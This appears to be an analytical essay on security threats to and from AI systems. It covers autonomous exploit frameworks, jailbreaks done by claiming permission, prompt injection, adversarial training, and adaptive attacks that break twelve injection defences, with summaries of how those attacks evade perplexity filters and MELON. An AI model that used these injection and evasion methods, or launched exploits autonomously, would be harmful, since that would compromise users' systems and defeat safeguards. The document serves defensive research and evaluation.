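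*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an exposed server running a framework connected to several language models. When a popular web application received a security patch, the framework compared the code before and after, identified the flaw the patch fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it at sites that might not have updated yet. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the finding and exploiting of flaws without a human in the loop. Attackers were also using free frameworks made for authorised security testing. On November 13 the FBI warned that attackers had used one of these, ARTEX, against organisations in finance, government, health care and other sectors since at least August.

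According to GTIG, autonomy has changed the speed and scale of intrusions, but they still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched software. Autonomous tools can exploit simple flaws and adapt their tactics to the target's responses. They also "trade stealth for velocity", in GTIG's words, leaving traces that make them easier to catch, although GTIG expects them to become stealthier.

Help Net Security also reports that zero-day exploits, which use flaws that have no patch yet, reached 22 in August 2026, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025. But this compares a single month with a year's average, and the figure covers attackers with and without AI. Meanwhile, defenders had to sort through large numbers of non-working exploits written by language models.

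Attacks on AI systems make up a smaller share of the records and mostly use familiar methods. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* identifies the criminals behind the six-hour theft as TeamPCP. Since March 2026, the group has also tampered with packages in public software repositories, where many AI developers get their tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the group's malware steals credentials and hides files in the folders that AI coding assistants use, where they attract little notice. The group then sells other criminals access to the victims' AI tools.

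Other attackers want the models themselves. Infosecurity Magazine describes a Chinese state-backed group that targeted AI research at North American institutions, and extortionists who stole models, prompts and source code and threatened to publish them. Stealing these files doesn't require knowing how a model can be fooled. Copying a model by sending it huge numbers of prompts, by contrast, exploits the model's answers. According to SecurityWeek, Google now tries to detect such campaigns as they happen and makes the answers less useful for training a copy.

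Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) has a wider view than most, but its sources reveal some attackers more readily than others. GTIG said in May that it draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, on Gemini and on its own research. It is therefore likely to notice attackers who use Gemini and attackers whose victims call in Mandiant. An attacker who runs a model on their own computer and manipulates an assistant whose owner never notices would probably not show up through either Gemini or Mandiant.

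### Careless attackers leave the logs

Talos has its logs because attackers made security mistakes. Biasini told Axios that they had accidentally exposed the files online. GTIG found the automated exploit framework on a server its operator had left open, and the September report describes another exposed server, which held a tool for managing stolen credentials. These records don't cover attackers who left no such files exposed.

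The effect could be large. Suppose that out of 1,000 attackers, 800 use simple methods and 200 use sophisticated ones, and that 5% of the first group expose their logs but only 0.5% of the second do. Investigators would find logs from 40 attackers using simple methods and one using sophisticated methods. They might conclude that about 2% of attackers use sophisticated methods, when the true share is 20%.

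Nobody knows the real rates. Carelessness and lack of skill are probably related, but they don't always go together. Talos credits the Hephaestus operators with a series of successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, even though they left records too. Someone who is excellent at finding flaws in other people's servers may still be lazy about securing their own.

This selection effect casts doubt on any statement about how rare sophisticated attacks are. It doesn't weaken the finding that simply claiming to have permission often works, because the logs record models accepting such claims, regardless of who typed them.

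### Lack of skill or lack of need

If the records are roughly right, most attackers use simple methods. They may be incapable of anything better, in which case defenders can expect improvements to last. But they may just have no reason to try harder, and then stronger defences would lead to stronger attacks, and defenders should expect to have to keep improving their systems.

Talos has some evidence that attackers lack skill. It found that an attacker's existing ability largely determined what they could achieve with AI. The person with the Android televisions did not understand their own program, and when the model began to resist, they mostly repeated that the devices were virtual machines. The injections that Google found on web pages also seem to come from people who couldn't do better or weren't trying to.

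But attackers need little skill once somebody else has done the difficult part. A French-speaking operator whom Talos rated as a novice-to-intermediate programmer used AI to turn public research on a software flaw into an automated system for stealing credentials. The system had a list of 9,180 hosts and had collected data from 54 targets. A novice could probably do something similar with a published prompt injection, so the lack of copying on the web needs another explanation. Google suggests that the attack was not worth much because, until recently, injection was difficult and a hijacked assistant often could not carry out a harmful action reliably. Google expects this to change as assistants become more capable and AI reduces the effort attacks take.

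There is a strong case that attackers don't need more sophisticated methods for jailbreaks. People claimed permission and the model complied. The Hephaestus operators were clearly capable of difficult technical work, but they got what they wanted from the models through careful phrasing and a division of labour. The phishers of 2022 were in a similar position. Blurring a logo takes almost no effort, and Apruzzese and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that an attacker would choose it over a method that takes far more computation.

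The phishing contest even shows people changing their method when the incentives change. The winning team, two researchers at the security company Kaspersky, had planned a standard attack that needs a great many queries. When they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred, they dropped it and worked out much more sophisticated alterations by hand. Contestants are not criminals, and these two had skills that many phishers lack, but they would have had no reason to use those skills if the easier standard attack could have won.

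The best way to separate the explanations would be to follow the same attackers before and after a defence improves. The Talos logs contain something similar in a few places, where they show what people did after a model refused. Some argued, some repeated themselves, and none of the people Talos describes invented a cleverer jailbreak. A Spanish-speaking operator looking for flaws in Telegram apps spent a long time trying to persuade one model, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work without refusing.

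So a stronger safeguard on one model may send attackers to another. If developers required proof of authorisation, attackers might also use more stolen accounts, which some already appear to be using, according to Axios. In either case, the developer would record fewer jailbreaks of the old kind, although attackers would be as active as before.

Indirect prompt injection gives attackers less choice of model. Someone who wants a particular company's files has to defeat the assistant that company uses and can't swap it for an uncensored one. They could pick an easier victim or steal passwords instead. But if the files are valuable enough and easier methods fail, the obvious next step is to write a better injection, and the crude examples on today's web pages are a poor guide to what it would look like.

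## How assumptions about the attacker decide the defence

Researchers who build defences need an attacker to train and test against, and they can't wait for better records of attacks. When they don't know what real attackers do, they tend to choose an attacker that is easy to define and whose success is easy to measure. That choice then determines the defence, including what it changes in the system and what drawbacks it has.

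### The small-change attacker

The best-studied attacker in the field takes an image and changes each pixel slightly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which set out the standard defence, starts with "a precise definition of the attacks our models should be resistant to". The model then learns to do as well as possible against the worst attack that fits the definition. As a formula, the training objective is:

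min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

x is an input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and y is its correct label. δ is the attacker's change to the photograph, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those within the usual limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel. θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner "max" gives the loss under the permitted change that does the most harm to this photograph. E averages that loss over the photographs the model is likely to receive, and the outer "min" finds the weights that make the average as low as possible.

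Trainers, like testers, have to settle for the worst change they can find. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual search. It starts from a small random change and uses the model's gradient to find which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss. It takes a small step in that direction, moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats. The trainer then updates the weights using the altered photograph and its correct label. Researchers call this adversarial training.

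Eykholt and colleagues also measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. An ordinary model classified 93.07% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 2.25% when they attacked it this way. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 51.59%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 82.60%.

The objective covers only the changes in S. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) points out that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel usually falls outside S because many individual pixels change a lot, though a person would hardly notice. The objective also leaves out attacks such as tampering with the training data, stealing the model or covering the stop sign with a bag.

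*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) showed how narrow the protection from adversarial training can be. It tested an adversarially trained model that reads handwritten digits, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break with small changes. One attack changed only background pixels, by any amount, so a person could still read the digit, and it succeeded every time. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six queries to cause an error.

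Making S larger would not solve this, because the background changes were so big that a set large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits. The model would then have to give the same answer for a 3 and an 8.

### Why researchers chose this attacker

Gilmer and colleagues found much the same rules in well over fifty defence papers. The attacker receives a random image, may change it slightly, and wins if the model gets it wrong. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable.

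Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with a worse picture to see the match. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Car designers have to handle missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them down.

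An attacker may not need to change the image. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model misclassifies one. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary images. With the CIFAR-10 figures above, the attacker would need about 14 tries on average against the ordinary model and about 6 against the adversarially trained one.

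The small-change attacker is popular partly because its attacks are easy to score. A tiny change leaves the correct label the same, so a computer can score any number of attacked images without a person looking at them. With larger changes, a person has to decide whether the picture still shows a stop sign. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped introduce this attacker in earlier work as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the solutions mostly have not carried over.

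A lack of evidence about attackers is only part of the explanation, because people already knew about spammers and video pirates in 2018. Gilmer and colleagues praise earlier work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were misspelling the words filters look for and built a filter that could handle the misspellings. A cleverer spammer could still have beaten that filter, but it addressed an attack that spammers were using at the time.

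### What researchers study and what companies run

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences, out of 1,549 at the four security conferences, and found that the research was narrow. All but 10 considered only deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. About 63% ran their experiments on images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where defenders face attackers every day. The review left out machine-learning conferences, so its results describe security researchers better than the whole field.

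The focus on deep learning matters because many companies also use simpler methods, such as decision trees. A decision tree has no gradient, so attacks and defences that rely on gradients may not work on it. Facebook's spam defence mixes both kinds of method, and few posts reach the layer where deep learning is most useful. Facebook would learn little about whether the whole system works from an experiment on one neural network that classifies images.

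Researchers also gave little attention to money. About 27% of the 88 papers mentioned no costs of any kind. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said that only three gave a figure in dollars and none counted the attacker's own time and skill.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) examines whether attackers could get the access that researchers assume. It compares the six attacks that researchers study most with survey answers from 271 people who work on AI systems. The table shows how many respondents gave outsiders the access each attack requires, and it lists adversarial examples separately for attackers who have the model and those who don't.

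| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Share of respondents who allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Adversarial examples, white-box | Model and inputs | 4.1% |
| Adversarial examples, black-box | Inputs, without the model | 34.6% |
| Copying the model | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
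| Inferring general properties of the training data | Model's weights | 4.8% |

All six attacks were possible against some systems, but Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they usually do. The search used in adversarial training, for instance, requires the model's gradient, and an outsider could get that directly from only 4.1% of these systems. Others might be vulnerable if the attacker could build a similar model, work out an attack on it, and use the same attack on the real one.

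The complaint about the number of queries is less convincing. Of 11 black-box attacks in an earlier survey, 8 needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most of those who allowed queries permitted either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. In total, about 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, so these attacks are a realistic threat to roughly a quarter of the systems. Attacks that need fewer queries would matter mainly for the 16% or so that allow fewer than 100.

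Most poisoning studies let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to theirs. These respondents may be less safe than their answers suggest, because some had collected part of their data from public sources, where an attacker could have planted poisoned data beforehand. Almost half of all respondents also adapted models that someone else had trained, and those models could already contain a backdoor.

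The survey relies on what respondents know about their own systems, and it can't account for an attacker who breaks in. Grosse and colleagues also left out people who only worked with tools such as ChatGPT, so we can learn little from the results about chatbots, whose users can type almost anything. The restrictions on outsiders' access may not last. Respondents who knew more about security did not give them less access, which suggests that access depends on other things, such as how the product works. A company that redesigns its product could expose its model without thinking about attackers.

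### Three ways to decide without knowing the attacker

Suppose a company can afford only one of two defences, P and S. Simple attacks use tricks such as blurring a logo, while optimised attacks use a computer to search for an input that fools the model. The figures are invented.

| | Simple attacks that succeed | Optimised attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Defence P | 80% | 20% |
| Defence S | 20% | 80% |

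Defenders can weight each kind of attacker by its estimated likelihood. In the full version of this approach, called adversarial risk analysis, the defender assigns probabilities to what attackers want, know and can do, predicts how they would act, and picks the defence with the lowest expected loss.

A defender who has mostly read research papers might believe that only 20% of attacks are simple. Defence P lets through 80% of simple attacks and 20% of the rest, so the defender would expect 32% of all attacks to succeed against it. Defence S has the reverse rates, so the defender would expect 68% to succeed and picks P. But if 90% of attacks are actually simple, P lets through 74% of all attacks, while S would have let through 26%.

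The defender can avoid this mistake just by knowing which kind of attack is more common, because S is better whenever more than half the attacks are simple. The evidence that most recorded attackers use simple methods would favour S, unless the records miss a great many sophisticated attackers.

However, the choice of defence can change what attackers do. If the company installs S and all the attackers switch to optimised attacks, 80% succeed. The original estimate may have been accurate, but only for attackers who had not yet faced S.

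Another approach is to guard against the worst case. P and S are equally bad by this standard, since each lets through 80% of one kind of attack. The company does best by this standard if it chooses between them at random with equal odds, which lets through an expected 50% of either kind. But if 90% of attacks are simple and stay that way, S alone would let through only 26% of attacks, about half as many as the random choice.

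Random choice also has practical limits. If the company tosses a coin once and keeps the result, attackers can find out which defence it has and use the attack that succeeds 80% of the time. The company would have to keep tossing the coin again and keep each result secret. Even then, attackers who can try repeatedly will have a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

A third approach weighs the damage from attacks against the cost of the defence. Suppose that a successful optimised attack does ten times as much damage as a simple one, and that 90 out of 100 attacks are simple. P lets through 72 simple attacks and 2 optimised ones, for 92 units of damage. S lets through 18 simple attacks and 8 optimised ones, for 98 units. P now does slightly better, even though most attacks are simple. But if P cost much more to run than S, the company should still choose S.

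The attacker's costs also affect the choice of defence. Against S, switching from a simple to an optimised attack raises the chance of success from 20% to 80%. If success is worth $100 to the attacker, switching pays only when the optimised attack costs less than $60 extra. A company that thinks the extra cost is higher can reasonably keep S, but should reconsider if new tools make optimised attacks cheap. Majumdar and Chavan's investment game formalises this kind of response.

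The attacker's gain may also differ from the defender's loss. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a company whose malware detector misses ransomware on a customer's computers. The customer may pay the ransom, but the company loses very little if its contract protects it, so it has less reason to pay for a better defence than the total damage would suggest.

The same reasoning applies to adversarial training. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model is better than an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time and use the expected method. Another defended model is never the best choice, however common attacks are. In Eykholt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, adversarial training lost 10.47 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gained 49.34 on attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, adversarial training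 is worth using only when at least 17.5% of the pictures are attacks. If a mistake on an attacked picture counts ten times as much, the threshold falls to about 2%.

### Whether most companies need a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies do not need a robust model. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, while a robust model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on ordinary inputs. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the two models perform equally well when z = A × p, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to perform as well.

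Few robust models lose so little accuracy, and they also cost far more to train. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake. If it costs ten times as much, the robust model is worth having even at about 86.3% accuracy, before counting training costs. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference can be much larger. An honest borrower who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, whereas a fraudster may move it to a country that won't help recover it.

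Raff and colleagues also rated how realistic each kind of attack is. They consider white-box attacks mostly impractical, because anyone with that much access to the model has easier options. Someone who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis, for instance, could more easily alter the patient's record. They consider black-box adversarial examples realistic, but often prefer remedies outside the model, such as requiring users to register or retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. In one of their cases, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a face recognition check and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have preferred people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key.

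This argument requires an estimate of p, which defenders usually lack. Raff and colleagues put it near zero for poisoning, based on their own judgement, although practitioners have reported cases. They also excluded manual attacks from their case studies, even though real attackers often work by hand. This removed Tay, probably the best-known poisoning incident.

A company can limit its uncertainty about how often attacks succeed by having people carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions. If the checkers examine 3,000 decisions and find no successful attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks caused fewer than 0.1% of the model's decisions in that period. The checkers would have to notice the wrong answers, but not know how the attacks worked. The company can't use this result to predict what attackers will do next month.

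Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They describe how researchers took apart an antivirus product made by Cylance and found text that could be added to malicious files to make them look safe. Because Cylance sold the product to home users, anyone could do the same, and a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies. Raff and colleagues also expect that attacking models will eventually become attackers' easiest option if companies improve only their ordinary security.

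Eykholt and colleagues agree that companies should defend the whole system, but they are more concerned with how researchers judge each other's work. They think researchers let attack papers assume almost unlimited access but expect a defence to withstand an attacker who knows everything about it and is never blocked. They examined 31 defences against adversarial examples in a popular software toolbox and found that every one either filters inputs or changes the model. At two major security conferences in 2023, they counted 21 papers on attacks using adversarial examples and only 4 on defences.

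One of those attack papers is about a hospital employee who looks at a patient's record without permission and makes other requests to hide the access from a detector. The attacker knows how the detector works and has at least partial knowledge of the hospital's access logs. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that 30% of an average week's log would be 24,749 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140 requests.

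They then tested a defence that the usual rules would exclude. An attacker searching for an adversarial example sends many similar images, so they used a detector that stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when two are too alike. A black-box attack on the adversarially trained model succeeded in all 100 trials without the detector and in 13 with it. Sending 15 rounds of unrelated images between attempts raised the number of successes only to 19, but with gaps of more than 35 rounds the attacker almost always succeeded. The detector would slow down an attacker who knew about it and might give the company time to respond, but it would not reliably stop them. An attacker could also use ordinary-looking queries to train a copy of the model, then search for attacks on the copy without alerting anyone.

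Reviewers' well-founded suspicion may explain the shortage of defence papers more simply than unfair reviewing does. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later turned out to be weaker than their inventors had reported. Eykholt and colleagues' stronger complaint is that some reviewers object without naming an attack that would work. They describe researchers who were told to test their defence against adaptive attacks when they had already done so. The researchers asked how to design a better attack, but the reviewers did not reply and the conference rejected the paper.

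Apruzzese and colleagues want companies to prioritise likely attacks, but they still accept research on the worst case because nobody can rule out that powerful attackers will target AI models later. Raff and colleagues also support research on adversarial examples, even if no attacker uses them, because it helps explain what models learn.

Goodfellow's co-authors suggested that a model which makes mistakes on more of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. He replied that it also matters whether attackers can find the mistakes easily, repeat them and use them against other models. A simple method may reliably find errors that random testing would almost never hit. He also thought that research on small changes to inputs could be useful for security later, even if no current attacker is limited to them.

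Prompt injection gives this argument some support. Google found that attackers on the web made little use of data-theft methods that researchers had already published, so defenders had some time to prepare. But the warning came from people who studied that specific attack. A model trained to withstand every small change to an image would still have no protection against an instruction hidden in an email. Eykholt and colleagues see prompt injection and jailbreaks as new forms of the problem that adversarial examples first revealed, and they worry that researchers will repeat the last decade's mistakes with language models.

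## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

A defence can stop the attacks its builders know about and still be easy to beat. Some automated attacks on language models add a string of nonsense to a planted instruction, because the search that builds the string keeps whatever characters make the model more likely to obey. A defender can measure a text's perplexity, which is how unlikely it would be in ordinary writing, and block anything that scores too high. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, found that such a filter caught 65% of these strings. When they changed the search to build strings that read more like normal language, the filter caught 1%.

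Both tests used the same filter. It detected a side effect of one attack method, which attackers could remove once they had a reason to. Attackers have no such reason in a static evaluation, because the attacks it uses usually date from before the defence existed.

Known attacks also tend to work best on the model they were developed against. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, saved the messages from 62 successful attacks on three models and sent them again. The messages worked in 67% of trials against the original model but in only 12% against the other two. A team that tests its model with attacks developed against another one may therefore get a reassuring score even if its own model has no defences. However, messages that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials.

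### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers had already seen this problem with images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them interfered with the attacker's search but did little to correct the model's mistakes. The usual search follows the model's gradient, so some defences added a processing step that has no usable gradient, and others added randomness. The adversarial examples still existed, but the usual search could no longer find them.

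The attackers got round this by replacing the awkward step with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over the randomness. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the better one still classified 47% of the attacked pictures correctly.

The same work lists warning signs that a test is too weak. For example, an attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, so if the attack sometimes fails, the attack is flawed.

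Researchers took the advice, at least formally. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then substantially weakened all 13 of the recent defences they picked from leading conferences. Many of the teams behind these defences had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Others had set their search to maximise the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search might not have produced a working attack.

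The new attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only well-known tools. Twelve of the 13 defence teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences.

### Propose, score, select, update

Testing then got worse in research on language models. Many teams tested their defences on a fixed list of old jailbreaks or injections, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, consider this worse than the testing in image research a decade earlier.

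They describe an adaptive attack as a loop. Suppose a tester wants to know whether text in a calendar entry can make an email assistant write to a stranger. A static test would plant a standard instruction, record that the assistant ignored it, and go on to the next case. An adaptive test continues from the failure:

1. Propose: write several candidate texts.
2. Score: plant each one, run the assistant and grade how close it came to sending the email.
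3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: use what happened to write the next batch, then repeat.

Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with four kinds of search. Gradient-based search uses the model's internal workings to choose which tokens (word fragments) to change. It works less well on text than on images, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. One popular version makes 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens. In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model, and training rewards it for texts that score well.

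The third kind imitates evolution. One language model rewrites the best earlier candidates, and another grades the results from 1 to 10, because a yes or no would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In the fourth kind, people do all of this themselves.

A high score can be misleading. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase over and over, which revealed no real weakness, so Nasr and colleagues checked successful attacks by hand. Rando and colleagues describe a similar problem on the defender's side. If a test uses a language model to judge which answers are harmful, a defence could use the same model as a filter and block every answer it flags. The defence would then get a perfect score no matter how many harmful answers the model missed.

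Zhan and colleagues used gradient-based search to attack eight defences for AI agents. They ran 100 test cases on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, with harmful instructions planted in material such as emails and reviews. Without any defence, the plain instructions worked 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. The best defence cut the success rate on Vicuna to 12%. Once they tailored the attack to each defence, it succeeded more than half the time in every case.

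One of the eight defences rewords outside text before the agent reads it, which should scramble a carefully built string. On Llama, an attack that didn't account for the rewording succeeded 8% of the time, while one designed to survive it succeeded 54% of the time.

The attackers had full access to the models and the defences, and they faced only one defence at a time. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how much each defence interfered with ordinary work. The results are strong evidence against these eight defences but weaker evidence about the larger models that companies use.

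### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues tested a wider range of defences, 12 in all, mostly on newer models. For eight of them, they used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works in a simulated office with email, chat and other tools. Each scenario pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal, and a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

The table gives attack success rates for seven of the defences on two models. The static attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive one is the evolutionary search with up to 800 queries per scenario. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed with each defence in place.

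| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
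| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static column for GPT-5 Mini is all zeros, even in the row with no defence. Anyone who tested a new defence on this model with the standard text would have reported complete success, even if the defence had no effect.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching defend a model by changing its prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Neither did much to protect Gemini, because emphasising the user's request doesn't stop an attacker from presenting the harmful action as a step towards fulfilling it.

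The next four rows show filters that try to recognise injections. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a stricter filter would also block a lot of real notes.

MELON, a defence against instructions planted in text that an agent reads, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, planted text probably caused them. A search for attacks that evade this check found planted texts that took effect only during the run with the user's request, so the actions in the two runs did not match.

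The remaining five defences did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, succeeded 2% of the time when static and 96% when adaptive. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two other defences that rely on training. Data Sentinel checks whether an input distracts a model from repeating a secret word, but the attacker still got the protected model to do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

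Some defences did help GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting, for example, lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs per scenario would raise the success rates again, which is likely because results varied a lot between runs. They left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because in most of their scenarios planted text can't change such a plan.

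The reinforcement-learning attacker received the method section of each defence's paper, and the evolutionary search adapted to the defence it was attacking. This is much closer to an automated adaptive attack than Tramèr and colleagues thought possible in 2020, but the programs missed attacks that people found.

### People against programs

More than 500 people took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge gave them a user's request, an attacker's goal and a box for the text they wanted to plant. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. They did not know which model they faced, or that some challenges included a defence.

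A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge, and contestants could take this prize from one another by finding a shorter text. Contestants beat every challenge, and the overall winner received $8,000.

The contest and the evolutionary search shared 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage therefore came from having many people with different ideas.

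Most individual submissions failed. With MELON protecting one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of them worked, compared with 11.1% without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was higher with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Contestants who had found a working text kept submitting shorter versions of it, so the rates partly reflect how long people went on trimming and don't show that Spotlighting makes attacks easier.

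### How many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A defence that stops nearly every attempt can still fail when many people attack it. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. At MELON's 0.4% attack success rate, 500 independent submissions would have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success.

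But attempts are seldom independent, partly because some scenarios are harder than others. Suppose half of all scenarios have a 2% success rate per attempt and the other half cannot be broken. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have broken only about 43% of the scenarios, and can never break more than 50%.

Attackers also learn from failure. Jain and colleagues measured this with 21 scenarios. In one, a coding assistant has another user's password in its context and must not reveal it. In another, an assistant that accepts or rejects conference papers reads a rebuttal in which the author has forged better review scores. Three models took turns as attacker and defender, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and kept its memory of earlier ones, while the defender started each round with no memory of the others.

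| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

These figures replace slightly higher ones, 8.3% to 19.0%, in Jain and colleagues' abstract for the ICML 2026 conference. Across all three models, the first round succeeded 0.3% of the time. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would produce at least one success about 4.7% of the time, but the actual figure was 11.4%.

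A separate experiment tested whether memory was the reason. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but no memory of them won none.

In another set of contests, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could see the earlier rounds. An attacker can often keep the model from seeing them by opening a new chat.

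The success rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more failures. The total also depends on the scoring rule, rising from 108 successes to 152 if every appearance of a protected text counts, even inside a refusal.

The averages also hide large differences between the models. In a larger repeat of some scenarios, Opus revealed the password in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. Gemini accepted the forged review scores in 26 of 60, and Opus never did. A company worried mainly about leaked passwords would choose the wrong model for its coding assistant if it relied on the table above.

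Adaptive tests can also show which part of a defence works. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the models to distrust late additions that contradict the original material. Across six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 41% to 26%. Forged review scores stopped working, but the password leaked just as often as before.

### Are the test attackers too strong?

Few real attackers have these advantages, and most of those in the available records used simple methods. In the tests of filters, the search attack received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which someone sending a malicious email would not normally see. Failed attempts are also riskier for real attackers, because each one may alert the target or get an account banned. One can fairly object that a 95% success rate under these conditions is weak evidence of the danger to an ordinary company.

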